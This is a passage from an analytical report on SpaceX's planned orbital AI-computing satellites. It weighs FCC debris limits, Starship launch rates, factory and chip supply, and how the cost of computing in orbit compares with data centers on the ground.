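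At full scale, burning up the satellites in the atmosphere risks damaging the ozone layer, while storing them leaves later generations with millions of tons of hardware they may have to clean up. For a fleet of a few thousand, ordinary re-entry is mostly fine.

### What the FCC has allowed

The November order accepted SpaceX's debris plan only for satellites below 600 km. Before deploying any higher, GeekRadar reports, SpaceX must apply to modify its license and submit a final debris plan.

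This altitude is a sensible limit because an AI1 that dies below it falls out of orbit in less than a year, so most failures there leave no lasting debris. In January, the FCC similarly deferred a decision on 14,988 more Starlink satellites meant for orbits above 600 km (SatNews, 2026).

The FCC also deferred SpaceX's request to use disposal orbits. Its normal rule requires satellites in this region to re-enter within five years of the end of their mission, and SpaceX must justify sending a satellite anywhere else before launching it. Until SpaceX gets that permission, it has to plan for its satellites to burn up on re-entry. The FCC has declined to examine how this would affect the atmosphere.

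The FCC went further in its January Starlink order, which gave its Space Bureau authority to pause deployment if debris risk passed set thresholds, Tom's Hardware reported. A trigger based on the whole fleet would suit Starmind better than limits on single satellites, and the license modification for the upper bands would be the natural time to add one.

SpaceX's twice-yearly reports to the FCC must also include the number of times operators had to act to avoid a close approach. A rise in that number will probably be the first sign of trouble, because it should come well before any collision.

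## Launches and factory output

SpaceX's target is 1 GW of orbital computing a year by the end of 2027, though sources disagree on whether that is a yearly rate or a total. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX unveils 11-million-square-foot Gigasat factory* (2026) gives both versions, but it also quotes Musk saying "an annualized rate of a gigawatt per year" in the June video.

The target is a rate, which is much easier to reach than a total. SpaceX could meet it by turning out 130 to 160 satellites in the last week of December 2027, even if it had built only a few hundred before then. Musk didn't make clear whether he meant satellites built or launched, but only the former fits the prospectus, which puts deployment in 2028 at the earliest.

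Musk hopes to multiply the rate by ten each year after 2027, reaching 10 GW by the end of 2028 and "maybe 100 gigawatts" a year later.

### Launches per gigawatt

One gigawatt takes about 6,700 AI1s at their peak rating of 150 kW, or 8,300 at the 120 kW average. SpaceX designed the current Starship to carry 100 metric tons. If each AI1 weighs 2.14 tons, as the company's power-to-weight claim implies, one Starship could lift 46.

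**Starship launches needed for 1 GW of AI1s (calculated)**

| Case | AI1s per launch | At peak rating | At average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full 100 tons, 2.14 tons each | 46 | 145 | 181 |
| Cargo bay full, or near-polar orbit | 30 | 222 | 278 |
| Full 100 tons, 4.6 tons each | 21 | 317 | 397 |

The middle row covers two limits that happen to give about the same answer, and one of them is volume. SpaceX expects a Starship to hold up to 60 of its V3 internet satellites, and AI1's solar array produces three times as much power as a V3's. If a folded AI1 took up as much room as two V3s, 30 would fit on a Starship.

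The choice of orbit also limits how much each rocket can carry. A rocket launched from Texas needs about 0.5 km per second more to reach a sun-synchronous orbit than to reach an orbit tilted 26 degrees. For an upper stage that carries 1,500 tons of propellant and weighs 170 tons on arrival, excluding cargo, the extra speed would cut a 100-ton payload to about 65 tons. A rocket could then carry only 14 AI1s, at 4.6 tons each.

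The larger August version barely changes the launch count if it also achieves 70 kW per ton, because SpaceX would need fewer but heavier satellites, and a gigawatt of satellites would still weigh about 14,300 tons. That is about 6.5 times the 2,213 tons SpaceX launched in 2025, when its Falcon rockets flew 165 times. The company's yearly mass to orbit grew by 40% in 2024 and 30% in 2025, which is very fast for the launch industry but far short of a tenfold increase.

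SpaceX told investors that reaching 100 GW a year would require launching about a million tons annually, using satellites with over 100 kW of computing per ton. That goal depends on a satellite with more computing per ton than AI1. It would still take 10,000 launches a year at 100 tons each, or about 27 a day. SpaceX is designing later Starships to carry twice as much, which would halve the number of launches.

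### The FCC deadlines

The last column below assumes that each satellite lasts five years.

**Launches needed to meet the FCC's deadlines (calculated, 46 AI1s per launch)**

| Satellites in service | Deadline | Launches to deploy them once | Launches a year to replace them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | November 2035 | 2,200 | 430 |
| 500,000 | November 2038 | 10,900 | 2,200 |
| 1,000,000 | November 2040 | 21,700 | 4,300 |

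Starting early wouldn't help SpaceX much with the last deadline, in November 2040, because every satellite in service then would have to be less than five years old. SpaceX would need to launch all one million after November 2035, averaging 12 launches a day for five years, or 26 a day if each satellite weighs 4.6 tons. If the fleet grew steadily from January 2028, SpaceX would have to launch about 1.8 million satellites to have a million working at the deadline.

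The 100,000 milestone is far more realistic. It requires a little over one launch a day for the five years before the deadline, about 2.6 times Falcon's 2025 launch rate.

### Where Starship stands

Starship began delivering payloads in the second half of 2026, as the prospectus said it would. It first reached orbit on September 28, on its 14th test flight, and released 26 V3 satellites. SpaceX made contact with all of them, according to a company summary reproduced in *SpaceX Report* (David, 2026). One of the upper stage's six engines shut down early, so controllers burned the other five for longer and cut the mission short as a precaution.

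Flight 15 went better. It released another 26 satellites, and on November 14, after about 22 and a half hours, SpaceX caught the upper stage with the launch tower's mechanical arms. Xinhua's *SpaceX completes 15th Starship flight test, spacecraft caught by launch tower* (2026) reports this as the first such catch. SpaceX had hoped to catch the booster too but diverted it to the Gulf of Mexico, where it exploded before splashdown, according to EconoTimes' *Starship Flight 15 Catches Ship as Super Heavy Explodes Before Splashdown* (2026).

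SpaceX has not yet shown that it can reuse either stage of the current Starship version. It caught an upper stage for the first time in November, so no earlier one could have flown twice. Dinner (2026) notes in *SpaceX launches Starship on ambitious 22-hour Flight 15 test* that SpaceX recovered three first-version boosters and flew two of them again, but hasn't recovered any boosters of the current, third version.

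Without upper-stage reuse, 145 launches a year would use up 145 upper stages and their 870 engines, even if SpaceX recovered every booster. If each upper stage flew ten times, 15 would be enough. SpaceX concedes in the prospectus that AI satellites at scale "need full Starship reusability to be economically compelling". It says it could launch early ones without full reuse, but more slowly and at higher cost.

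The two payload flights also carried much less than a full load. At roughly two tons each, 26 V3 satellites weigh about 52 tons, about as much as 24 AI1s. A half load is normal for a test flight, and Starship may be able to lift 100 tons, but SpaceX has yet to demonstrate that.

The biggest gap is in launch rate. SpaceX flew Starship four times between May and mid-November 2026, with 46 days between the last two launches. At 145 launches a year, SpaceX would launch one every two and a half days.

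### Permitted launches

US agencies use environmental approvals to limit how many Starships can fly from each site. These were the limits in early 2026, when the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved launches from pad 39A, as reported in KeepTrack's *FAA Approves Starship Launches from LC-39A, FCC Accepts Orbital Data Center Filing*.

| Site | Starship launches allowed a year |
|---|---|
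| Starbase, Texas | 25 |
| Pad 39A, Kennedy Space Center, Florida | 44 |
| Pad 37, Cape Canaveral, Florida | 76 |
| **Total** | **145** |

The total is exactly enough for 1 GW of AI1s in the most favorable case, but SpaceX also needs Starship for its new Starlink satellites and for NASA's Moon program, in which a single landing requires many refueling flights.

The FAA raised Starbase's annual launch limit from five to 25 in 2025, and SpaceX could ask for more or build at new sites. But the company also needs a license for each kind of flight, and after a serious mishap the FAA can keep Starship grounded until it accepts the investigation. A single bad launch could easily halt flights for months, however many are planned.

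### The Gigasat factory

SpaceX plans to build AI1 at Gigasat, a factory in Bastrop, Texas, east of Austin. Tesla North's *SpaceX Just Unveiled Its First AI Satellite* describes the site as more than 1,000 acres with 11 million square feet of "building potential", so the often-quoted square footage is the planned size. According to Tom's Hardware, the factory will make solar ingots, wafers and cells, circuit boards, Starlink terminals and the satellites themselves.

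When Musk announced Gigasat in June, the solar buildings were under construction and work on the satellite building was about to begin. In August, Jin (2026) reported in *Тут собирают спутники Starlink* that a further expansion of SpaceX's existing Bastrop plant would take a year. That expansion is weak evidence about whether the AI1 production line is on time.

The Real Deal's *Musk’s SpaceX eyes 11M sf “Gigasat” factory in Bastrop County* (2026) compares the planned factory with Tesla's car factory near Austin, which is a million square feet smaller. Tesla started building that factory in mid-2020 and made its first cars there in late 2021, but took well over another year to reach 5,000 a week. That record makes a first AI1 from Gigasat by late 2027 believable. Tom's Hardware also considers a 2027 start credible, because much of the work resembles what SpaceX already does for Starlink.

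Reaching the full rate the same year is much less believable. SpaceX launched roughly 3,000 Starlink satellites in 2025, after six years of practice. To reach one gigawatt a year, it would have to build more than twice as many AI1s, each with a rack of AI computers and a liquid cooling system.

SpaceX's schedule leaves little time to learn from the AI1 prototypes. The company plans to launch two in early 2027, according to Billionaires.Africa (2026), less than a year before it wants to be building at least 130 satellites a week. With Starlink, SpaceX launched two prototypes in February 2018, the first batch of 60 satellites 15 months later, and the thousandth satellite almost three years after the prototypes. If the AI1 prototypes reveal a problem with the radiators or pumps, SpaceX may have to choose between delaying production and building satellites with a known fault.

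### Chips and solar cells

At 72 chips per satellite, 1 GW of AI1s needs 480,000 to 600,000 AI chips. SpaceX can probably get that many. Tom's Hardware reports that the company's Colossus II site in Memphis has 555,000, and SpaceX added 1 GW of computing on the ground in the year to June 2026. But SpaceX can't install the chips it sends to orbit in Memphis, where they could earn money sooner.

The number rises to about 5 million at 10 GW a year and about 50 million at 100 GW. SpaceX warns in its prospectus that orbital AI at scale needs "significantly more" chips than it can get now. It has no long-term contracts with its chip suppliers and buys through individual purchase orders. If SpaceX's orders grew tenfold a year while memory output grew by the 20% that Musk cited in August, its share of the world's memory would have to rise more than eightfold each year.

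To supply chips, SpaceX is planning a factory called Terafab with Tesla and Intel. The long-term goal is to produce a terawatt (1,000 GW) of computing hardware a year, which Tom's Hardware equates to 100 to 200 million advanced chips, implying 5 to 10 kW per chip. At AI1's ratio of about 2 kW per chip, a terawatt would take nearly 500 million chips.

Tom's Hardware objects that SpaceX, Tesla and xAI have never manufactured a chip, yet want to start with one of the most advanced processes. The objection became weaker in April, when Intel joined the project, because Intel has made chips for more than 50 years. But neither Intel nor Tesla has to stay in the project, and as of June 1 the partners hadn't settled a schedule or budget for any specific part.

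In August, *Teksas staje się sercem kosmicznej AI?* (Wojciechowska, 2026) placed Terafab in Grimes County, northwest of Houston. In October, *SpaceX And Tesla Are Building A Massive New Factory* (Frank, 2026) still described the factory as a plan. An advanced US chip factory usually takes three or more years from groundbreaking to volume production, so Terafab will almost certainly be too late for the 2027 and 2028 targets.

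Solar cells look like a smaller problem. A gigawatt of AI1s at peak rating needs about 4 square kilometers of panels, and the world's factories, most of them in China, already make several hundred gigawatts of silicon panels a year. At 100 GW a year, SpaceX would need the equivalent of roughly a tenth of that output. It can't use rooftop panels, because its panels must be far lighter and survive radiation. Making them from the ingot up gives SpaceX control over weight and radiation resistance, but requires starting several kinds of factory at once.

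### How much to trust the dates

SpaceX's prospectus of June 1 says that the timeline for launching 100 GW a year "may be difficult or impossible to determine", but a week later Musk suggested the end of 2029.

Critics can point to many missed dates. In 2011, Musk announced that Falcon Heavy would first launch in 2013, but it did not fly until 2018. On September 28, 2019, he said he wanted Starship to reach orbit within six months. Starship got there exactly seven years later, although some earlier test flights had deliberately stopped just short of orbit. Ars Technica's Eric Berger accepts that SpaceX might succeed, but according to Basenor's summary of his July analysis, he concludes that the business case depends on Starship performing exceptionally well.

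The usual reply is that SpaceX is often late but reaches goals that others thought impossible. This is largely true. Many people in the industry doubted that anyone could profitably land and reuse orbital rockets, but by March 2026 SpaceX had reflown one Falcon booster 34 times. Its record is a good reason to expect that some AI1s will fly, but because that record includes frequent delays, it gives little reason to believe the dates.

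Falcon 9 is probably the best guide to how quickly Starship can improve. SpaceX first landed a Falcon booster in December 2015, reused one in March 2017, and made 165 Falcon launches in 2025. If Starship took half as long to reach that launch rate after its first upper-stage catch, it would do so in late 2031. On that schedule, and assuming the satellite works, SpaceX is more likely to reach 1 GW a year in the early 2030s than in 2028.

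SpaceX could launch a small fleet much sooner. One full Starship a month would carry about 550 AI1s a year, or 66 MW at their average rating. It could plausibly reach that rate in 2028 or 2029 with the launch permits and chip suppliers it already has.

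## Cost against data centers on the ground

At 2026 launch prices, a kilowatt of AI computing would cost about 50% more in orbit than on the ground, even if AI1 is as light as SpaceX claims. The gap could close if launch prices fell to roughly $185 per kilogram. But chips are the largest cost in both places, so free sunlight saves less than a tenth of the total. A modest rise in chip losses can cancel that saving.

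### Why chips matter more than electricity

*To Boldly Go*, SemiAnalysis's study of orbital costs (Nishball, Myana and Holbrook, 2026), prices a small cluster of 16 Nvidia B300 chips that draws 30.5 kW. On the ground, the computers cost about $986,000, and their share of the building, power equipment and cooling costs $382,000.

**Cost of one B300 chip per hour in 2026, from Nishball and colleagues (rounded)**

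| Cost | Ground | Orbit |
|---|---|---|
| Computers | $1.81 | $2.00 |
| Building and cooling, or satellite and launch | $0.36 | $6.29 |
| Operations, including ground electricity | $0.21 | $0.36 |
| **Total** | **$2.37** | **$8.64** |
| **Total after spares and lost time** | **$2.49** | **$10.91** |

Under the study's assumptions, electricity accounts for about 18 cents of the $2.37 ground cost, so free power would reduce that cost by only 8%. The computers cost more per hour in orbit mainly because of financing. Nishball and colleagues assume that investors would want a 15% annual return on an orbital project, compared with 10.3% on the ground.

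Forethought also finds that chips account for most of the cost. It assumes that computers cost $25.6 billion per gigawatt in every scenario, which is 68% of the five-year cost of a data center on the grid. Van Berkel puts computers at $12 to $20 billion per gigawatt, or 35% to 40% of construction costs. That looks low, because the SemiAnalysis prices work out to about $32 billion. If van Berkel is right, buildings and power make up more of the cost, and moving to orbit could save more.

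### The cost of a kilowatt

Launch cost per kilowatt is the price per kilogram multiplied by the satellite's mass per kilowatt. SpaceX claims 70 kW per ton, or 14.3 kg per kilowatt. Launching one kilowatt would then cost about $21,400 at $1,500 per kilogram, Forethought's figure for current prices. It would cost $2,900 at $200 per kilogram and $1,400 at $100.

Five years of ground electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour costs about $3,500 per kilowatt, excluding cooling. Launch costs less than the electricity it replaces if the price is below about $245 per kilogram. This comparison leaves out the cost of the satellite and the savings from not needing a building.

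The fuller comparison below uses these assumptions:

- Computers cost $25,600 per kilowatt and last five years in both places. Everything bought up front carries a financing cost of 10.3% a year.
- The ground building, with its power and cooling equipment, costs $12,500 per kilowatt and lasts 15 years, as in the SemiAnalysis study.
- Cooling and other overheads add 25% to the ground electricity bill.
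- Staff, maintenance and taxes on the ground cost $300 per kilowatt a year, close to van Berkel's figure. Orbital operations cost the same, which is between Forethought's near-zero and the roughly $700 that SemiAnalysis expects by the mid-2030s.
- The satellite costs $5,000 per kilowatt without its computers and lasts five years. Forethought's totals imply about $5,400 in its cautious case and $3,300 in its middle one.
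- The ground operator keeps 5% spare capacity. The satellite loses 10% of its output, about 7% to dead chips if 3% fail each year and 3% to pauses in the Earth's shadow.

**Five-year cost of one kilowatt of AI computing (calculated)**

| Cost | Ground | Orbit, at $200 per kg |
|---|---|---|
| Computers | $34,000 | $34,000 |
| Building, power equipment and cooling | $8,400 | None |
| Satellite without computers | None | $6,600 |
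| Launch | None | $3,800 |
| Electricity | $4,400 | None |
| Staff or satellite operations | $1,500 | $1,500 |
| Spares and lost output | $2,400 | $5,100 |
| **Total** | **$50,700** | **$51,000** |

The orbital and ground totals are nearly equal. At a launch price of $1,500 per kilogram, the orbital total rises to about $78,400, which is 55% more than on the ground. At $100 per kilogram it falls to $48,900, a saving of 4%, and even free launches would increase the saving to only 8%.

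The break-even launch price is about $185 per kilogram. It matches SpaceX's target by coincidence, and the estimate isn't precise enough to show that hitting the target would be enough to break even.

Under these assumptions, one AI1 with a 150 kW peak would cost $3.8 million for computers, $750,000 for the rest of the satellite, and about $400,000 for launch. The $750,000 is the weakest number, because it must cover a 600-square-meter solar array, a pumped cooling system, thrusters, lasers and assembly. Those parts weigh about 1.5 tons in the optimistic mass budget, so SpaceX would have to build them for roughly $490 per kilogram. Many outside estimates for Starlink satellites are nearer $1,000. Even if launches were free, SpaceX could spend no more than about $1.1 million on those parts before AI1 cost more than a data center on the ground.

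### How easily the break-even price moves

Each row below changes one assumption. "None" means that orbit would cost more even if launches were free.

**Break-even launch price for AI1 (calculated)**

| Change | Price per kg |
|---|---|
| No change | $185 |
| Satellite weighs 30.7 kg per kW, as with existing hardware | $85 |
| Satellite weighs 40 kg per kW | $65 |
| Satellites last seven years, as do chips in both places | $270 |
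| Satellites last four years, but chips on the ground last five | None |
| 1% of chips fail each year | $305 |
| 9% of chips fail each year | None |
| Satellite without computers costs $3,300 per kW | $300 |
| Satellite without computers costs $10,000 per kW | None |
| Financing in orbit costs 15% a year | None |
| Ground electricity costs 14 cents per kWh | $350 |

A heavy satellite makes the launch target harder to reach but doesn't rule out breaking even. Early failures and expensive financing are more serious economic risks because they affect the computers, which cost about nine times as much as a $200-per-kilogram launch. Critics who focus on weight may therefore be overlooking these risks.

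The estimated cost of chip failures depends on whether replacement chips count as an extra cost of operating in orbit. Forethought assumes that 9% of chips fail each year and adds 38% to the cost of launch and all other non-chip hardware. It adds nothing for the chips, because a ground operator would have to buy the same replacements. On this basis, AI1 could still break even at that failure rate with a launch price of about $110 per kilogram.

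That is fair if ground operators pay full price for replacements. But the service charge in the SemiAnalysis study is less than 2% of the computers' price, which suggests that suppliers cover most of the replacement cost. Suppliers are unlikely to replace chips in orbit.

On December 1, Nvidia unveiled Kyber Galaxy, a 72-chip computer it designed with SpaceX for use in orbit, according to *One Million Satellites, 175 Gigawatts* (Heffernan, 2026). It is a third of the size of the ground version, which should save weight. But if it cost 10% more than an ordinary rack, the extra cost would wipe out almost all of AI1's remaining margin, and launches would have to be almost free for AI1 to break even.

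Chips also lose value before launch. *Orbital Data Centers*, the Jet Propulsion Laboratory study, gives an example in which an orbital computer loses 20% of its value each year as better hardware becomes available on the ground. At that rate, a six-month delay between buying the chips and switching them on costs about $2,400 per kilowatt, nearly as much as launching them at $200 per kilogram. Chips on the ground lose value too, but an operator with power ready can start using them much sooner.

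### What a launch might cost

In August, SpaceX repeated its projection of a 99% fall in launch costs, according to Axios' *SpaceX tops revenue expectations in first earnings report after IPO* (2026). The $185 target is about 88% below the $1,500 that Forethought gives for current launches. The market research firm PitchBook (2026) estimates that full reuse of Starship could reduce SpaceX's internal launch costs by about 80% at scale, so its forecast is closer to SpaceX's than the 99% figure suggests.

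Forethought estimates that a Starship costs $90 million to build. If SpaceX threw away both stages after one flight, launch would cost about $475 per kilogram. Using each booster ten times but losing every upper stage would lower that to $228. The table shows Forethought's estimates for full reuse with a 150-ton load, along with the same estimates recalculated for the 100 tons that the current Starship is designed to carry and for the 65 tons it might lift to a sun-synchronous orbit.

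**Launch cost per kilogram with full reuse (Forethought's flight costs)**

| Flights per vehicle | 150 tons | 100 tons | 65 tons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $93 | $140 | $215 |
| 25 | $51 | $76 | $117 |
| 50 | $32 | $48 | $74 |
| 100 | $19 | $29 | $45 |

In AI1's dawn-dusk orbit, launch would still be slightly too expensive if each vehicle flew ten times, but 25 flights would make it cheap enough. SpaceX has flown individual Falcon boosters more than 30 times, but it has not yet reused either stage of the current Starship.

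These figures are SpaceX's costs, not what it would charge others. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, who did a similar calculation for Google, estimate that a larger future Starship could cost SpaceX $60 a kilogram if each part is used ten times. Customers would pay nearly $250 a kilogram at the highest estimates of SpaceX's profit margin. Orbital computing could therefore make sense for SpaceX years before it does for a company that has to buy launches.

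Google's team also forecast launch prices from past ones. It found that SpaceX's price per kilogram had fallen by about 20% each time the total mass launched doubled. If that trend continued from Falcon Heavy's $1,800, the price would fall below $200 by about 2035, after roughly 1,800 Starship flights. With 72% less mass launched, it would still fall to about $300.

Falcon's prices haven't followed that curve. The curve starts at about 400 tons launched, and SpaceX had reached 7,400 by June 2026, which should have lowered the price to about $700 per kilogram. The SemiAnalysis study puts Falcon 9 at $1,400 to $1,800 per kilogram. SpaceX's costs may have fallen faster than its prices, with the company keeping the difference as profit. But the forecast depends on Starship restarting a decline in customer prices that has largely stalled.

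### Why the cost models disagree

The main studies answer somewhat different questions. Figures marked "implied" come from dividing the studies' totals.

**Assumptions and results of the main cost studies**

| Study | Mass per kW | Launch price per kg | Satellite without computers, per kW | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | About 40 kg (implied) | $50 to $250 | $3,300 to $5,400 in the two costlier cases (implied) | Parity near $100 per kg |
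| Agüera y Arcas and colleagues | About 20 kg | $200 | Left out | Launch costs about as much as ground electricity |
| Nishball and colleagues | About 33 kg (implied) | About $1,600 in 2026, then falling | About $49,000 in 2026 (implied) | Over four times the ground cost in 2026, parity around 2040 |
| van Berkel | 10 kg | $200 | Left out | Launch costs $2 billion per GW |
| *Orbital Data Centers* | 40 kg | No forecast | No forecast | Launch and satellite together must cost under $250 to $1,000 per kg |

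The estimates differ most on the price of the satellite. SemiAnalysis starts with a small satellite built with 2026 technology, while Forethought prices equipment that factories would make in bulk. A satellite of AI1's size would cost about $7.4 million under SemiAnalysis's assumptions and $500,000 to $800,000 under Forethought's. SpaceX builds thousands of satellites a year, so its cost should be much closer to the lower figures than a startup's would be, but it hasn't built an AI1 yet.

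Much of the remaining disagreement comes from the dates the estimates cover. In Forethought's six scenarios, a gigawatt of data center capacity costs $36.8 to $42.5 billion over five years on the ground. In orbit, it costs $48.2 billion at a launch price of $250 per kilogram, $35.0 billion at $100 and $30.3 billion at $50. Forethought forecasts that orbit will reach cost parity in three to five years, between about 2029 and 2031. In the SemiAnalysis base case, orbit is still about 30% more expensive by the early 2030s. The two studies therefore differ by about 30% for that period, much less than the fourfold gap that critics quote for 2026.

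Forethought also assumes a satellite almost three times as heavy as AI1 is supposed to be. If SpaceX achieves the weight it claims without spending more on materials, Forethought's break-even price of $100 is too strict.

Google's threshold of $200 per kilogram is based only on a comparison of launch costs with ground electricity costs. Google spread the launch cost of a Starlink satellite over five years and got about $810 per kilowatt a year, compared with $570 to $3,000 for ground electricity. The calculation leaves out the cost of the satellite, the computers and the ground building, and it counts all of the satellite's solar power, including power that wouldn't reach the computers. The result is good evidence that launch costs would no longer be prohibitive at $200 per kilogram, but it doesn't show that data centers would be cheaper in orbit than on the ground. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues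 acknowledge that it isn't a full economic analysis.

*Orbital Data Centers* leaves out computers too, because both sides need them, and compares the rest with ground infrastructure at $10,000 to $40,000 per kilowatt:

(launch price + satellite price) × mass per kW + data links + operations ≤ ground infrastructure

At AI1's claimed 14.3 kg per kilowatt, the study's simple test allows launch and satellite together to cost $700 to $2,800 per kilogram, before the other two terms are counted. The fuller comparison above allows only about $535, mainly because it accounts for a building on the ground outlasting three generations of satellites. The simple test ignores that difference, so it favors orbit. It does account for satellite failures, which raise the cost of delivered computing by 27% if 10% of satellites fail each year and by 58% if 20% do.

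*Space AI Infrastructure* (2026) gives the same $250 to $1,000 range but treats it as a budget for building the spacecraft alone. That is too lenient, because the range in the Jet Propulsion Laboratory study also has to cover launch.

Consultants are more hopeful about demand than about costs. BCG estimates that satellites could capture 10% to 15% of the global AI data center market by 2040, in uses where orbit has an advantage. Even a 10% share would be a large business, though most AI computing would stay on the ground. Bain calls launch economics the biggest challenge in scaling up.

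### Musk's forecast and solar power without batteries

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Musk said that space would be the cheapest place for AI and that this "will be true within two years, maybe three at the latest" (Goldman, 2026, *Elon Musk is pushing to build data centers in space*). *SpaceX-Nvidia Orbital AI Supercomputer* (Open Magazine, 2026) puts the first Starmind satellite in late 2027, which leaves about a year after the first flight to reach the lowest cost by January 2029, the later of his two dates.

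SpaceX looks very unlikely to compete on cost with data centers on the ground soon, because it would need cheap satellites, low failure rates and routine Starship reuse almost immediately. Jeff Thornburg, who led development of Starship's Raptor engine, told Goldman that a properly working system was at least three to five years away and that mass production would come after 2030. He also warned against betting that Musk would fail in the long run.

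Sam Altman dismissed orbital data centers by comparing launch costs with the price of power on Earth and noting that broken chips would be hard to fix in space. At $1,500 per kilogram, launch alone costs about six times as much as five years of ground electricity, so Altman is right about 2026. A drop to $200 per kilogram would greatly weaken the argument about power, but not the one about repairs.

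SpaceX's best cost argument is that a satellite in a dawn-dusk orbit gets almost constant sunlight, so it doesn't need large batteries. Forethought estimates that a ground solar plant that supplies one kilowatt day and night, without gas, costs about $20,300, including $14,000 for batteries. A Starlink-style array that supplies the same power in orbit costs about $1,200 before launch. With solar panels, smaller batteries and a gas turbine, the ground cost falls to about $5,600, and Forethought estimates that orbital power would break even at a launch price of $250 per kilogram.

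That calculation compares the full price of a ground plant with the price of an array that lasts five years. If the ground plant lasts 20 years and both cost 10.3% a year to finance, the break-even price falls to about $75 against solar with gas. It is still about $450 against solar with batteries alone, if the batteries also last 20 years. Constant sunlight is therefore a strong advantage only over an all-solar data center, and developers would probably build one that also uses gas. SpaceX's own AI business, for example, installed gas generators in Memphis.

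### What earlier capacity is worth

Getting power sooner could be worth more than getting it cheaply. Nishball and colleagues report that a new grid connection in northern Virginia takes about seven years. They estimate that bringing 200 MW online six months early is worth $400 to $500 million, or $2,000 to $2,500 per kilowatt. For AI1, that would justify paying $140 to $175 more per kilogram for launch. A year's lead would raise the break-even launch price from $185 to around $500 per kilogram.

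But buyers have faster options on the ground, which limits what they should pay for orbital data centers. The same study estimates that grid-connected data centers cost $12 to $15 million per megawatt and those with their own generators cost $15 to $20 million. Avoiding the wait for a grid connection therefore adds perhaps $3 to $5 million per megawatt. Former Bitcoin mines already have power connections, and converting them can cost as little as building a new grid-connected site, but they can supply only about 8 GW by 2028.

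These options are also fast. Forethought notes that xAI opened its first Memphis data center in 122 days. But it also cites an industry count of $98 billion in US projects that local opposition had blocked or delayed by mid-2025. Still, AI1 won't enter service before 2028, so a buyer who needs power in 2027 can't wait for it.

Getting power sooner is also worth little while chips are scarce, and SemiAnalysis expects data centers to have tens of gigawatts of spare capacity over the next few years. It models an "Elon Musk scenario" in which ground construction peaks in 2028 and stays low for decades while chip production keeps growing. In that scenario, the cost of orbital data centers comes close to the cost of those on the ground by the early 2030s, and orbit becomes the only place to expand. This is the strongest version of SpaceX's case, but it requires governments and power companies to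 fail for decades to fix limits on ground construction that developers are already paying to get around.

### What customers and investors are paying for

SpaceX's large computing deals are for data centers on the ground. The AI company Anthropic has agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for Colossus 1 in Memphis, according to Engadget's *SpaceX's first public earnings statement shows the financials of an AI company*. Vested Finance's *SpaceX’s First Earnings Report Was Strong* describes Google's June deal, worth about $920 million a month, as a sale of existing capacity, all of which was on Earth.

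The same article says SpaceX had $6.7 billion of cloud revenue under contract for the third quarter. Three months of full payments from Anthropic and Google would account for $6.5 billion of that. The deals are good evidence that customers will pay SpaceX for computing, but they don't show that anyone will pay extra to have it in orbit.

SpaceX's own data centers on the ground may be AI1's toughest competition. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* reports that an earlier draft of the prospectus put the cost of the first two Colossus II clusters at $2.7 million per megawatt, about a quarter of the industry benchmark. It calculates that SpaceX could earn back its infrastructure spending in under a month. The $2.7 million can't include the chips, which cost about ten times as much, so earning back the full cost would take far longer. But if SpaceX can build the rest of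 a data center that cheaply, AI1 would cost more than a data center on the ground even if launches were free.

Orbital data centers could make money even if they cost more than those on the ground. The SemiAnalysis study puts revenue from AI cloud contracts at $12 to $13 million per megawatt a year. At those prices, AI1 could cover its costs with launches at around $750 per kilogram. Using AI1 would be attractive if SpaceX had more chips than it could power on the ground, but until then the same chips would earn a bigger profit in Memphis. Rental prices may also fall as supply grows.

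SpaceX's spending also favors data centers on the ground, where it still has all its AI capacity. It made $18.4 billion in capital investments in the second quarter of 2026, according to Michigan Public's *SpaceX's revenue rises as its once-soaring stock price drifts back to Earth* (2026), and $15.8 billion of that went to AI, according to Engadget.

The share price is weaker evidence. SpaceX had lost close to $500 billion in market value from its June peak when it reported those results in August (Fortune, 2026). The shares then fell by as much as 11% and traded below their $135 offering price, according to The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030*. Investors were reacting mainly to the cost of AI in general, nearly all of it on the ground, so little can be inferred from the fall about their view of AI1.

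SpaceX has $100 billion in cash and marketable securities, according to Axios, so it can afford to launch some AI1s at a loss. Forethought argues that SpaceX has a strategic reason to accept early losses, because it could secure customers and orbits before a rival has a comparable rocket. At a launch cost of $1,500 per kilogram, a year's output of 550 satellites would cost about $2.3 billion more over five years than the same computing on the ground. SpaceX invested eight times that much in one quarter, so even several hundred working AI1s wouldn't be good evidence that running AI in orbit had become cheaper than running it on the ground.
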